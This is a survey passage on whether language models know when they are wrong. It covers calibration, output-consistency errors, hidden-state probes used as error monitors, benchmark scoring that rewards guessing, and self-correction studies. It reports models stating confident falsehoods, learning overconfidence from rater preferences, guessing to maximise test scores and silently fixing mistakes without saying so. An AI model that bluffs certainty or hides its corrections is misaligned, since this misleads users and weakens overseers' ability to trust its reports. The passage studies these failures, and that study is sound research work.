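and ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the output consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88. The model's accuracy on this question, meaning its chance of picking the right option, is 0.01. The table compares this with two other cases.

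| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The formula doesn't contain the right answer, so it gives the same value in the first and last rows. On a graph of output consistency against accuracy, these cases form a U shape.

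### Training models to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. The study used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. One arithmetic question is 48,213 × 87, with four options that all start with 4 and end with 1, so neither digit identifies the answer.

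The researchers first asked the models, without extra training, to state how likely they were to be right before answering each question. Across models and question sets, the average correlation between these percentages and the models' accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then attached a linear probe to the end of each network and trained it, along with a small number of extra weights inside the network, to predict the original model's accuracy. On topics left out of the training set, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the improvement may have come from replacing the written percentage with a probe rather than from the training.

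A model can be highly confident in answers that are reliably wrong, even with a correlation of 0.73. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence formed a U shape when plotted against accuracy. It was high on questions the model reliably got right and on many it reliably got wrong. This confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

The predicted accuracy on these four-option questions also never fell below 25%, although the true accuracy often did. Egan and Elga's argument implies that a coherent reasoner choosing among four options can't put its chance of being right below 25%. But the trained probe didn't choose the answers, so it could have predicted 5% without contradiction if it had detected that the model was about to pick a wrong option.

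The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training set included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in medicine or the academic subjects, their confidence followed output consistency again.

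The researchers then measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. Confidence tended to match accuracy on questions close to the training data, and to match output consistency on questions further away.

Yax and colleagues describe these as two kinds of self-assessment. One measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, which is possible for any question. The other relies on a record of how well the model has done on particular topics, which an outside observer could also compile. Such a record doesn't transfer well to other topics. The order of learning fits this account. Confidence began to follow output consistency early in training and matched accuracy on the academic and medical training questions only later. The match with accuracy did not carry over to new topics.

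The researchers repeated the experiments with a probe halfway through the network, because the original probe sat at the end, where the model computes its token probabilities, and might simply have picked up output consistency from there. Confidence measured at the halfway point still followed output consistency, but it largely stopped matching accuracy.

They conclude that errors with high output consistency "may not be detectable from the inside", because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that this kind of training did not teach these models to detect such errors on unfamiliar topics. Most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the leading models probably have. The questions were all multiple-choice, and the models answered without reasoning first, so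 they had no chance to notice a mistake along the way. The probe also made its prediction before the model answered, so the experiment didn't test the case in which a model rereads its finished answer.

People may have a similar weakness. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see reflects how consistent their answers are more than how accurate they are.

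### Errors that repeat

Consistent errors also occur when models write their own answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all matched it in meaning. In one example, a model names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, but the answer is magnesium. In another, it says we see a new moon when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, but we see a full moon then. The same mistake about aluminium appears on some websites, so the model may have learned it there, but the researchers couldn't confirm this without the training data.

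Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one sample to the next, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to the leading models of 2026.

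The researchers then tested several error detectors on four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
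| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was among the best detectors of errors that varied, but on consistent errors it did no better than guessing, and sometimes much worse. When a model repeats an error every time, its answers fall into one group and the entropy is close to 0. Some correct answers vary more, so semantic entropy rates them as more likely to be wrong than the repeated errors.

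Sampling can also hide doubt in the token probabilities. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a common setting, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong one-token answer and 0.1 to the right one. At this temperature, the model outputs the wrong answer with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and all 15 samples will be wrong about 83% of the time. In practice, though, reading the token probabilities directly was only slightly better than semantic entropy at finding consistent errors.

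The probes did worse on consistent errors than on others, but still much better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that such errors leave no trace inside a model. Unlike the probes of Yax and colleagues, these read hidden states the model computed after processing its own answer. The researchers improved accuracy further by having a second model process the same question and answer, then combining a probe on its hidden states with the first probe. This helped because different models often don't share consistent errors. The second model's contribution is an internal error signal only if the two models count as one reasoner.

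### Why models guess

A model may answer as if it were certain even when its probabilities indicate doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this partly to how developers test models. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average, while abstaining scores none. Guessing therefore always has the higher expected score, even when the question asks for someone's birthday and p might be 1/365. Of the ten popular tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives at most partial credit.

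*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their choices learn to sound confident.

The tendency to produce falsehoods begins earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If it has no information about someone's birthday, a well-calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365. It then samples one and states it like any other fact, so the sentence doesn't show the uncertainty in the token probabilities. The paper proves that, for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated model's error rate after this first stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

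Later training can also make the probabilities less reliable. The paper reproduces measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

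which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a filter in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore penalise Google for using the filter. When the question stated the scoring rule, the filter improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested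 for wrong answers.

But stating the rule did not make the models cautious. Without the filter, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

Better scoring can only make a model withhold an answer when its confidence is below the threshold for answering. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97%, it will still answer when the threshold is 90%. To catch such an error, training would have to lower the probability the model gives to the wrong option.

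### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One way to train confidence is to have the model state a probability q with each answer and to penalise it by the square of the gap between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

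By itself, this penalty rewards useless answers. A model could name Atlantis as the capital of Australia, state a confidence of 0%, and receive no penalty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with a point for a right answer. A model that states q = p then expects a reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This average score rises with p, so the model does best if it gives its most likely answer and states its confidence honestly. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

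Such training can only use differences that the network can detect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with very high output consistency and gets 900 right, and no other internal signal separates the 100 errors from the correct answers. The best it can do is state 90% confidence every time, which is calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. This could explain the results of Yax and colleagues, who also trained their models with a squared penalty. On unfamiliar topics, output consistency may have been the most useful information the probe could find.

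### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, awards points for right answers, deducts them for wrong ones, and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. A net score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

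In late 2026 these rates differ widely between leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between its two scores implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of those it doesn't answer correctly.

Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of 57%, but only about 13% of its full answers are wrong. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 79 right and 12 wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. A program that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models.

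Models have improved greatly on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test first appeared. It attributed the high rankings of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to their accuracy, and those of Anthropic's models to a low hallucination rate. It has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the progress.

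But newer models do not always abstain more. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain than its predecessor did. Its hallucination rate (the share of questions it answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly) rose by 14 points to 50%, even though its net score improved. The rate fell for OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without any loss of accuracy. Declining questions at random would have lowered accuracy, so GPT-6 Astra probably has some internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, though it still gives wrong answers to about half of the ones it can't.

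## What hidden states reveal about a model's errors

Probes on a model's hidden states can catch some errors that the model makes every time, which repeated sampling rarely exposes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's hidden states as it processed true and false statements, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). The classifiers told the two apart with 60–80% accuracy, including on new topics, and did better than methods based on the model's output probabilities, which also depend on sentence length and word frequency. Hadas Orgad and colleagues examined models' own answers in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They found most of the information about correctness in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Sydney" in a longer sentence. In some cases the hidden states encoded the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one.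 But detectors trained on one kind of task worked poorly on others, which suggests that models don't have one general signal for error.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, lists of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

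The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states, each time using 29 of the test's 30 argument patterns and testing the probe on the one left out. The probe predicted validity with 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.964. Probes on the first few layers did little better than guessing, and the AUROC reached about 0.95 only around layer 16, so the network seems to compute information about validity as it processes the text.

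The probe partly detects whether a conclusion sounds plausible, since adding "not" to a conclusion often makes it sound odd whatever the premises are. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe, which had an AUROC of 0.817. The AUROC was 0.828 with premises from an unrelated problem and 0.962 with the right premises. Much of the probe's success therefore did not depend on logic. The premises mattered most when the altered conclusion used the same words in different roles, as if "Anna paid Ben" had become "Ben paid Anna". For these conclusions, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

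In another test, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the right answer to some other problem, so no position looked more plausible than another. The probe's AUROC was 0.70 with two or three moves. With four to six moves, it was only 0.58, barely above chance, and the model apparently couldn't follow the ant that far.

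The model lost most of its information about validity at the last step, when it chose between YES and NO. It computes a score for each answer, and the gap between the scores is larger for valid conclusions. This gap, which can be measured without a probe, separates valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. But the YES score was higher on all 1,200 trials, so the model always answered YES. The average gap was 4.6 standard deviations from the point where the answer would change to NO. Shifting that point by a constant fitted on other argument patterns raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

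The model also answered YES nearly every time before developers trained it to be agreeable, which suggests that this training did not cause the bias.

In larger models of the same family, a probe found less extra information. In the model with 8 billion parameters (8B), the gap between the two scores had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.989 for the probe. Some extra information remained, though, because on the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

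Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947, while the probe on hidden states reached 0.818. The models' wrong conclusions were often visibly incomplete fragments. A probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well errors can be predicted from the text alone.

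### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe can also predict errors by recognising hard questions, as the first section explained. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tries to separate signals of a question's difficulty from information about the particular answer. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers four times for every token. A probe predicted whether the model's answer to a logic puzzle would be right from the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

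On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe did, so question difficulty could explain much of the result. It can't explain all of it, because when the probe was given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs. But a separate language model trained to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was visible in what the model had written.

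An earlier version of the test let the probe read everything up to the line labelled "final answer". In a later audit of 1,557 answers, 56% already contained the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer that was already written instead of predicting one.

### Confidence stored after the answer

Neuroscientists call confidence first-order if it comes from the same signal that produced the decision, as a token probability does. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished decision, as in the rereading case from the first section.

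Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, looked for an evaluation of this kind, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it might do so as soon as the answer is complete and store the result. The hidden state at the line break can distinguish these possibilities because the network has by then processed the answer but not the request.

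Three of their experiments changed this hidden state directly:

- They took the average difference between the states after high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added it to the state at the line break or subtracted it. The model's stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The same change one token later had no effect.
- They replaced the tokens of confident answers with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer assess what it had answered. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring only the original state at the line break brought some of the confidence back.
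- They copied the state from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence answer had no comparable effect.

The changes at the line break were most effective in earlier layers than those where changes just before the rating were most effective, as we would expect if the model stores its confidence after the answer and retrieves it later. The stored state also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not explain.

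### Which errors Gemma rejects

The same model was then the subject of *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, in which Kumaran and colleagues showed it its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It had answered 75.5% of them correctly. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, this works out roughly as follows:

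| Gemma's answer | Gemma confirms it | Gemma rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (755) | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong (245) | 167 | 78 |

A rejection is good evidence of an error, since about five in six rejected answers are wrong. A confirmation is much weaker evidence, raising the chance that an answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%.

The researchers then looked only at the wrong answers and tried to predict which of them Gemma would reject. Token probabilities predicted this about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 in one analysis and 0.53 in another. Stated confidence did better, at 0.74 and 0.70, and a probe on the hidden state at the line break reached 0.96. These results support the second-order account, because token probabilities should have predicted the verdicts if Gemma judged its answers by the same signal it used to choose them.

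The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's later verdict on its own answer, rather than how well it detected errors. Across all the questions, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no", but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. After most wrong answers, the stored evaluation was favourable, and Gemma went on to confirm the answer. A monitor built on this probe would therefore predict Gemma's verdict early but miss most of its errors.

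Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o, and 2% of irrelevant answers. These figures don't establish a bias in favour of its own answers, because the questions differed. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to every question, including the many that Gemma could answer correctly, while Gemma's own errors came only from questions it had got wrong.

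After rejecting a wrong answer, Gemma changed it 97% of the time, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which changes would succeed only slightly better than chance (0.61), and stated confidence did not predict this at all.

The results were less clear on a different task, in which Gemma judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or was neutral. On the neutral cases, it confirmed 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. Among the answers it confirmed, it was more confident in the wrong ones.

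### Interventions on the stored signal

A state that predicts Gemma's verdict might still play no part in producing it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues again replaced the tokens of the answer with averages, this time before asking Gemma for its verdict on 1,000 questions. They used a statistic called d′ to measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning guessing. The replacement lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the original state at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. The state at that one position therefore contains enough information to support most of Gemma's error detection.

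Restoring the state at two later positions had no effect on the verdicts, although a probe could read the coming verdict there just as it could at the line break.

When the researchers removed the information at the line break by replacing its state with an average, Gemma's verdicts were as good as before. Doing the same to the last token of the answer ruined the verdicts in the earlier layers but did much less damage by layer 27, where d′ was 0.82. Replacing both states in that layer lowered d′ to 0.31. The network seems to store the evaluation in both places, so it can do without one copy. Someone who had replaced only the state at the line break could easily have concluded that it didn't matter. Results were similar for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

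### Commitment and correctness

If the stored signal mainly predicts what a model will say about its answer, stated confidence may have the same limitation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second stage. It then decided whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt.

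In Gemma 4 31B, the hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A probe for abstention reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66, no better than a combination of the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated combinations of the hidden state's numbers. Before the model had answered, the AUROC was 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate.

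A gap like this doesn't by itself show that confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for half of its answers and 60% for the other half, is right at exactly those rates, and abstains whenever it gives 60%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. The signal that drives a decision predicts that decision more easily than it predicts a fact about the world.

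Kumaran therefore took the four models that answer without writing out their reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. If the remainder were further evidence about the answer, it should predict both abstention and correctness. Its median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of a model's evidence about its answer. That is reasonable for these four models, because their token probabilities predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did. In the models that reason first, neither measure was clearly better.

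Gemma 4 abstained more often when Kumaran moved its hidden state in the direction of low stated confidence, even after removing the part of that direction shared with token probabilities. Stated confidence and token probabilities were partly separate in other experiments too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), their correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and using both predicted abstention better than using either alone.

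"90% confident" may be closer to a statement that the model will stand by its answer than to a 90% chance that the answer is right. It would still be a weak internal error signal, because stated confidence was usually somewhat lower for wrong answers.

### Mistakes in long reasoning

The answers in the trivia experiments were only a few tokens long. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, instead studied two Qwen3 models, with 4B and 8B parameters, that reason at length about hard mathematics problems. They trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether the final answer would be right, and its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote that it was checking or going back over a step, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for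 the 8B model. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require as evidence that a probe was using information in the hidden states.

They also wanted to know which failures the probe missed. They took each attempt that ended in a wrong answer, restarted the model from various points along it, and counted how often it then reached the right answer. This gave them three types of failure:

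- **Beyond the model:** even from the start, it succeeded at most 10% of the time.
- **Ruined by one step:** it had a better chance than that until a particular step, and never again afterwards.
- **Near miss:** its chance stayed above 10% at every point they tested, so another attempt might well have worked.

For the 8B model, the probe rated 47% of the near misses as probably correct, compared with 81% of the attempts ruined by one step and a similar share of the failures on problems beyond the model. This is probably because the model is still uncertain between a right and a wrong path in a near miss, whereas the steps that follow a single bad one can all be consistent with each other. If the model drops a minus sign and then does the algebra correctly, most of its reasoning is just like that of a correct solution. The probe would then share a weakness with output consistency, which also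 misses errors that don't leave the model uncertain.

But a second probe, which Subhnil and colleagues trained on how often the restarts succeeded, gave the opposite ranking. When they compared a random attempt ruined by one step with a random near miss, the first probe rated the ruined attempt as more likely to be correct 76% of the time, and the second did so only 40% of the time. Both probes read the same layers of the same model, but their training differed in several ways, so we can't say which difference caused the reversal. Still, the reversal means that the first probe's blind spot is partly due to the probe itself, and that the hidden states contain more information about these failures than that probe used.

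None of the individual probes could reliably find the step that ruined an attempt. These steps tend to come late, and a rule that used only the length of the reasoning to guess a late step did at least as well. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs.

### Silent recovery from inserted mistakes

Reasoning models sometimes recover from a mistake without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted simple arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into models' reasoning and let them continue. In one example, the error carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer of $18.

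Three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, often recovered from mistakes without acknowledging them. When their reasoning on school-level word problems contained a wrong result, they still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, but openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 43% of mistakes and silently recovered from another 20%.

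A model could also get the right answer by ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem again. To test this, the researchers hid the question so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from, or made it begin its answer with the words "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery still occurred in both cases, and also on new problems that the models couldn't have memorised.

Phan and colleagues then subtracted the average hidden state in normal runs from the average in runs with silent recovery, and called the result the critique vector. The tokens it makes more likely include "Wait", "Nope" and "however". Adding the vector to a model's hidden states improved its ability to find mistakes in written solutions by about 5 percentage points on one test. On the word problems with inserted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting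 it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The gains on ordinary problems were smaller and less consistent, and adding the vector sometimes made a model reject correct steps.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. Without inserted errors, the 8B model's reasoning reached a wrong result in 17.5% of the word problems. Its final answer was still right in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all the problems), and none of the other models did better. A probable reason is that an inserted error such as "3 + 4 = 6" conflicts with what the model would have computed by itself, so something in the network still favours 7. A mistake the model makes by itself is less likely to conflict with anything in the network. Experiments with inserted errors may therefore overstate how well models detect their own.

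### Teaching a model to state what a probe finds

Most users can't attach a probe to a model. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried to make the model itself state the information that a probe can read:

1. A reasoning model answers trivia questions and states its confidence in each answer.
2. A probe reads the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
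3. A program replaces the confidence in the text with the probe's estimate.
4. The researchers train an earlier version of the model, from before its training as an assistant, on the edited text.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so 66% replaced 85% in the training text.

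After this training, the average calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on three sets of questions from outside the training data. Its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less, from an AUROC of 0.715 to 0.783. The original model had stated high confidence but answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly, so much of the gain came from lowering its confidence.

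The probe had mainly learned which questions the model could answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers worked about as well as picking the most common one.

On some multiple-choice questions, the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order in which the options appeared. The probe gave these answers an average confidence of 67%, and the trained model's confidence also stayed high. The probe had not detected these misconceptions, so training could not pass that information on to the model.

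Such training doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on the agreement among its sampled answers. The preregistered experiment failed, and the training worked only after a later change.

### The probe as an outside reader

These experiments may not show that models know when they are wrong. The main reason for doubt is that a probe is trained on thousands of answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, and the model has no access to those marks. The probe may detect errors by combining numbers that the network itself never combines, just as a blood test can reveal anaemia that the patient doesn't know about.

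Several results support this objection. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes that ranked the same kinds of failure in opposite orders, so a probe's output depends on its training as well as on the model. Gemma's hidden states contained readable information at two positions that did not influence its verdicts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes several attempts to improve a model's answers using a probe's signal, for example by changing the model's hidden states or giving it more computation on questions that the probe rated as hard. None worked, and the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the signal.

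The objection doesn't apply to all the evidence. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, and Qwen3-0.6B gave valid conclusions a larger gap between its scores for YES and NO. Both signals appeared in the models' own outputs, without a probe. The interventions also show that a stored evaluation helps to produce Gemma's verdicts and its stated confidence. At least some models therefore have an internal error signal and use it.

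The interventions don't show that this signal is accurate. The evidence that a model uses a signal is strongest for signals that predict its own verdict or its willingness to commit to an answer, and these are only loosely related to the truth. Probes trained on correctness can be better at finding errors, but there is much less evidence that models use the information those probes read. In Gemma 4, the states that predicted abstention were almost unrelated to the states that predicted correctness. It may be possible to train models to rely more on the states that predict correctness, as Xi and colleagues tried to do, but their method was limited to what the probe had found.

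A monitor can act on a probe's score without the model's involvement, so for catching errors it may not matter whether the model uses the information. The source of the probe's labels matters more, because developers can train a probe only on errors that somebody has already recognised. If the people who prepare the answer key share one of the model's misconceptions, they will mark the resulting wrong answers as right, and the probe will learn to score such answers as correct.

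## Whether models find their own mistakes when they check

Anyone can ask a model to check its own work, whereas developers need a set of marked answers to train a probe. In self-verification, a model judges its own answer without outside feedback, and in self-correction it also changes the answer. To correct itself, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Google's PaLM 2 puts four words in alphabetical order. Its fourth step omits the word "hypochlorite", but its fifth step lists all four words correctly. Someone who checked the reasoning should object to step 4, even though the final answer is right.

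### The first experiments

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in the multiple-choice test often sound relevant, and the researchers think that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it towards choosing a different option.

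Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same method, but they used the answer key to stop the model as soon as its answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Even a model that guessed at random would improve under this rule, because it could never change a right answer and would get another try after each wrong one.

When a model already gets most questions right, reviewing its answers without the answer key can spoil many more answers than it can fix. Suppose a model gets 955 of 1,000 questions right, as GPT-4 did on the word problems. If its review fixed all 45 mistakes but spoiled 5% of the right answers, it would lose about 48 right answers and end up with a slightly worse score.

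Tyen and colleagues tested models' ability to locate mistakes separately from their ability to repair them. They collected 2,186 of PaLM 2's solutions to five kinds of task, such as sorting words, multi-step arithmetic and keeping track of objects that people swap. For most tasks, human annotators with no special expertise then marked the first mistake in each solution, and they nearly always agreed. The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, gave the exact location of the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

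To test repair, the researchers had PaLM 2 rewrite the step containing its first mistake, without telling it what was wrong, and continue from there. This corrected 18–44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5–22% when it rewrote a random step.

Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati reported a similar pattern in 2024 for GPT-4 on number puzzles, graph colouring and planning. GPT-4 did much worse when it criticised its own solutions, and much better when a reliable outside program checked them. Such a program can check a plan by carrying out the moves and testing whether they reach the goal.

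### What has changed since 2023

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are much better at locating mistakes. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test by Tyen and colleagues. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged 84% across the five tasks. It scored 91% on arithmetic, compared with 43% for GPT-4 using the method that worked best for it overall. Word sorting remained difficult, at 64%.

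The mistakes in this test were PaLM 2's, so the scores measure how well a model can check another model's work. Von Recum and colleagues also studied how models deal with mistakes in their own reasoning. They chose 600 mathematics problems that all the models in the study could solve, interrupted each model's reasoning at various points, and inserted material such as a wrong step or a made-up fact. When the models continued, they usually still reached the right answer. On one set of problems, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after the researchers inserted five wrong steps.

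These models had already shown they could solve the problems, so the results, like those with inserted arithmetic errors in the previous section, may overstate how well the models detect their own mistakes.

### The same mistake in two places

A model that confirms its own wrong answer may be unable to recognise the mistake, or it may be able to but judge its own work more leniently than other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same mistake in two different parts of a conversation.

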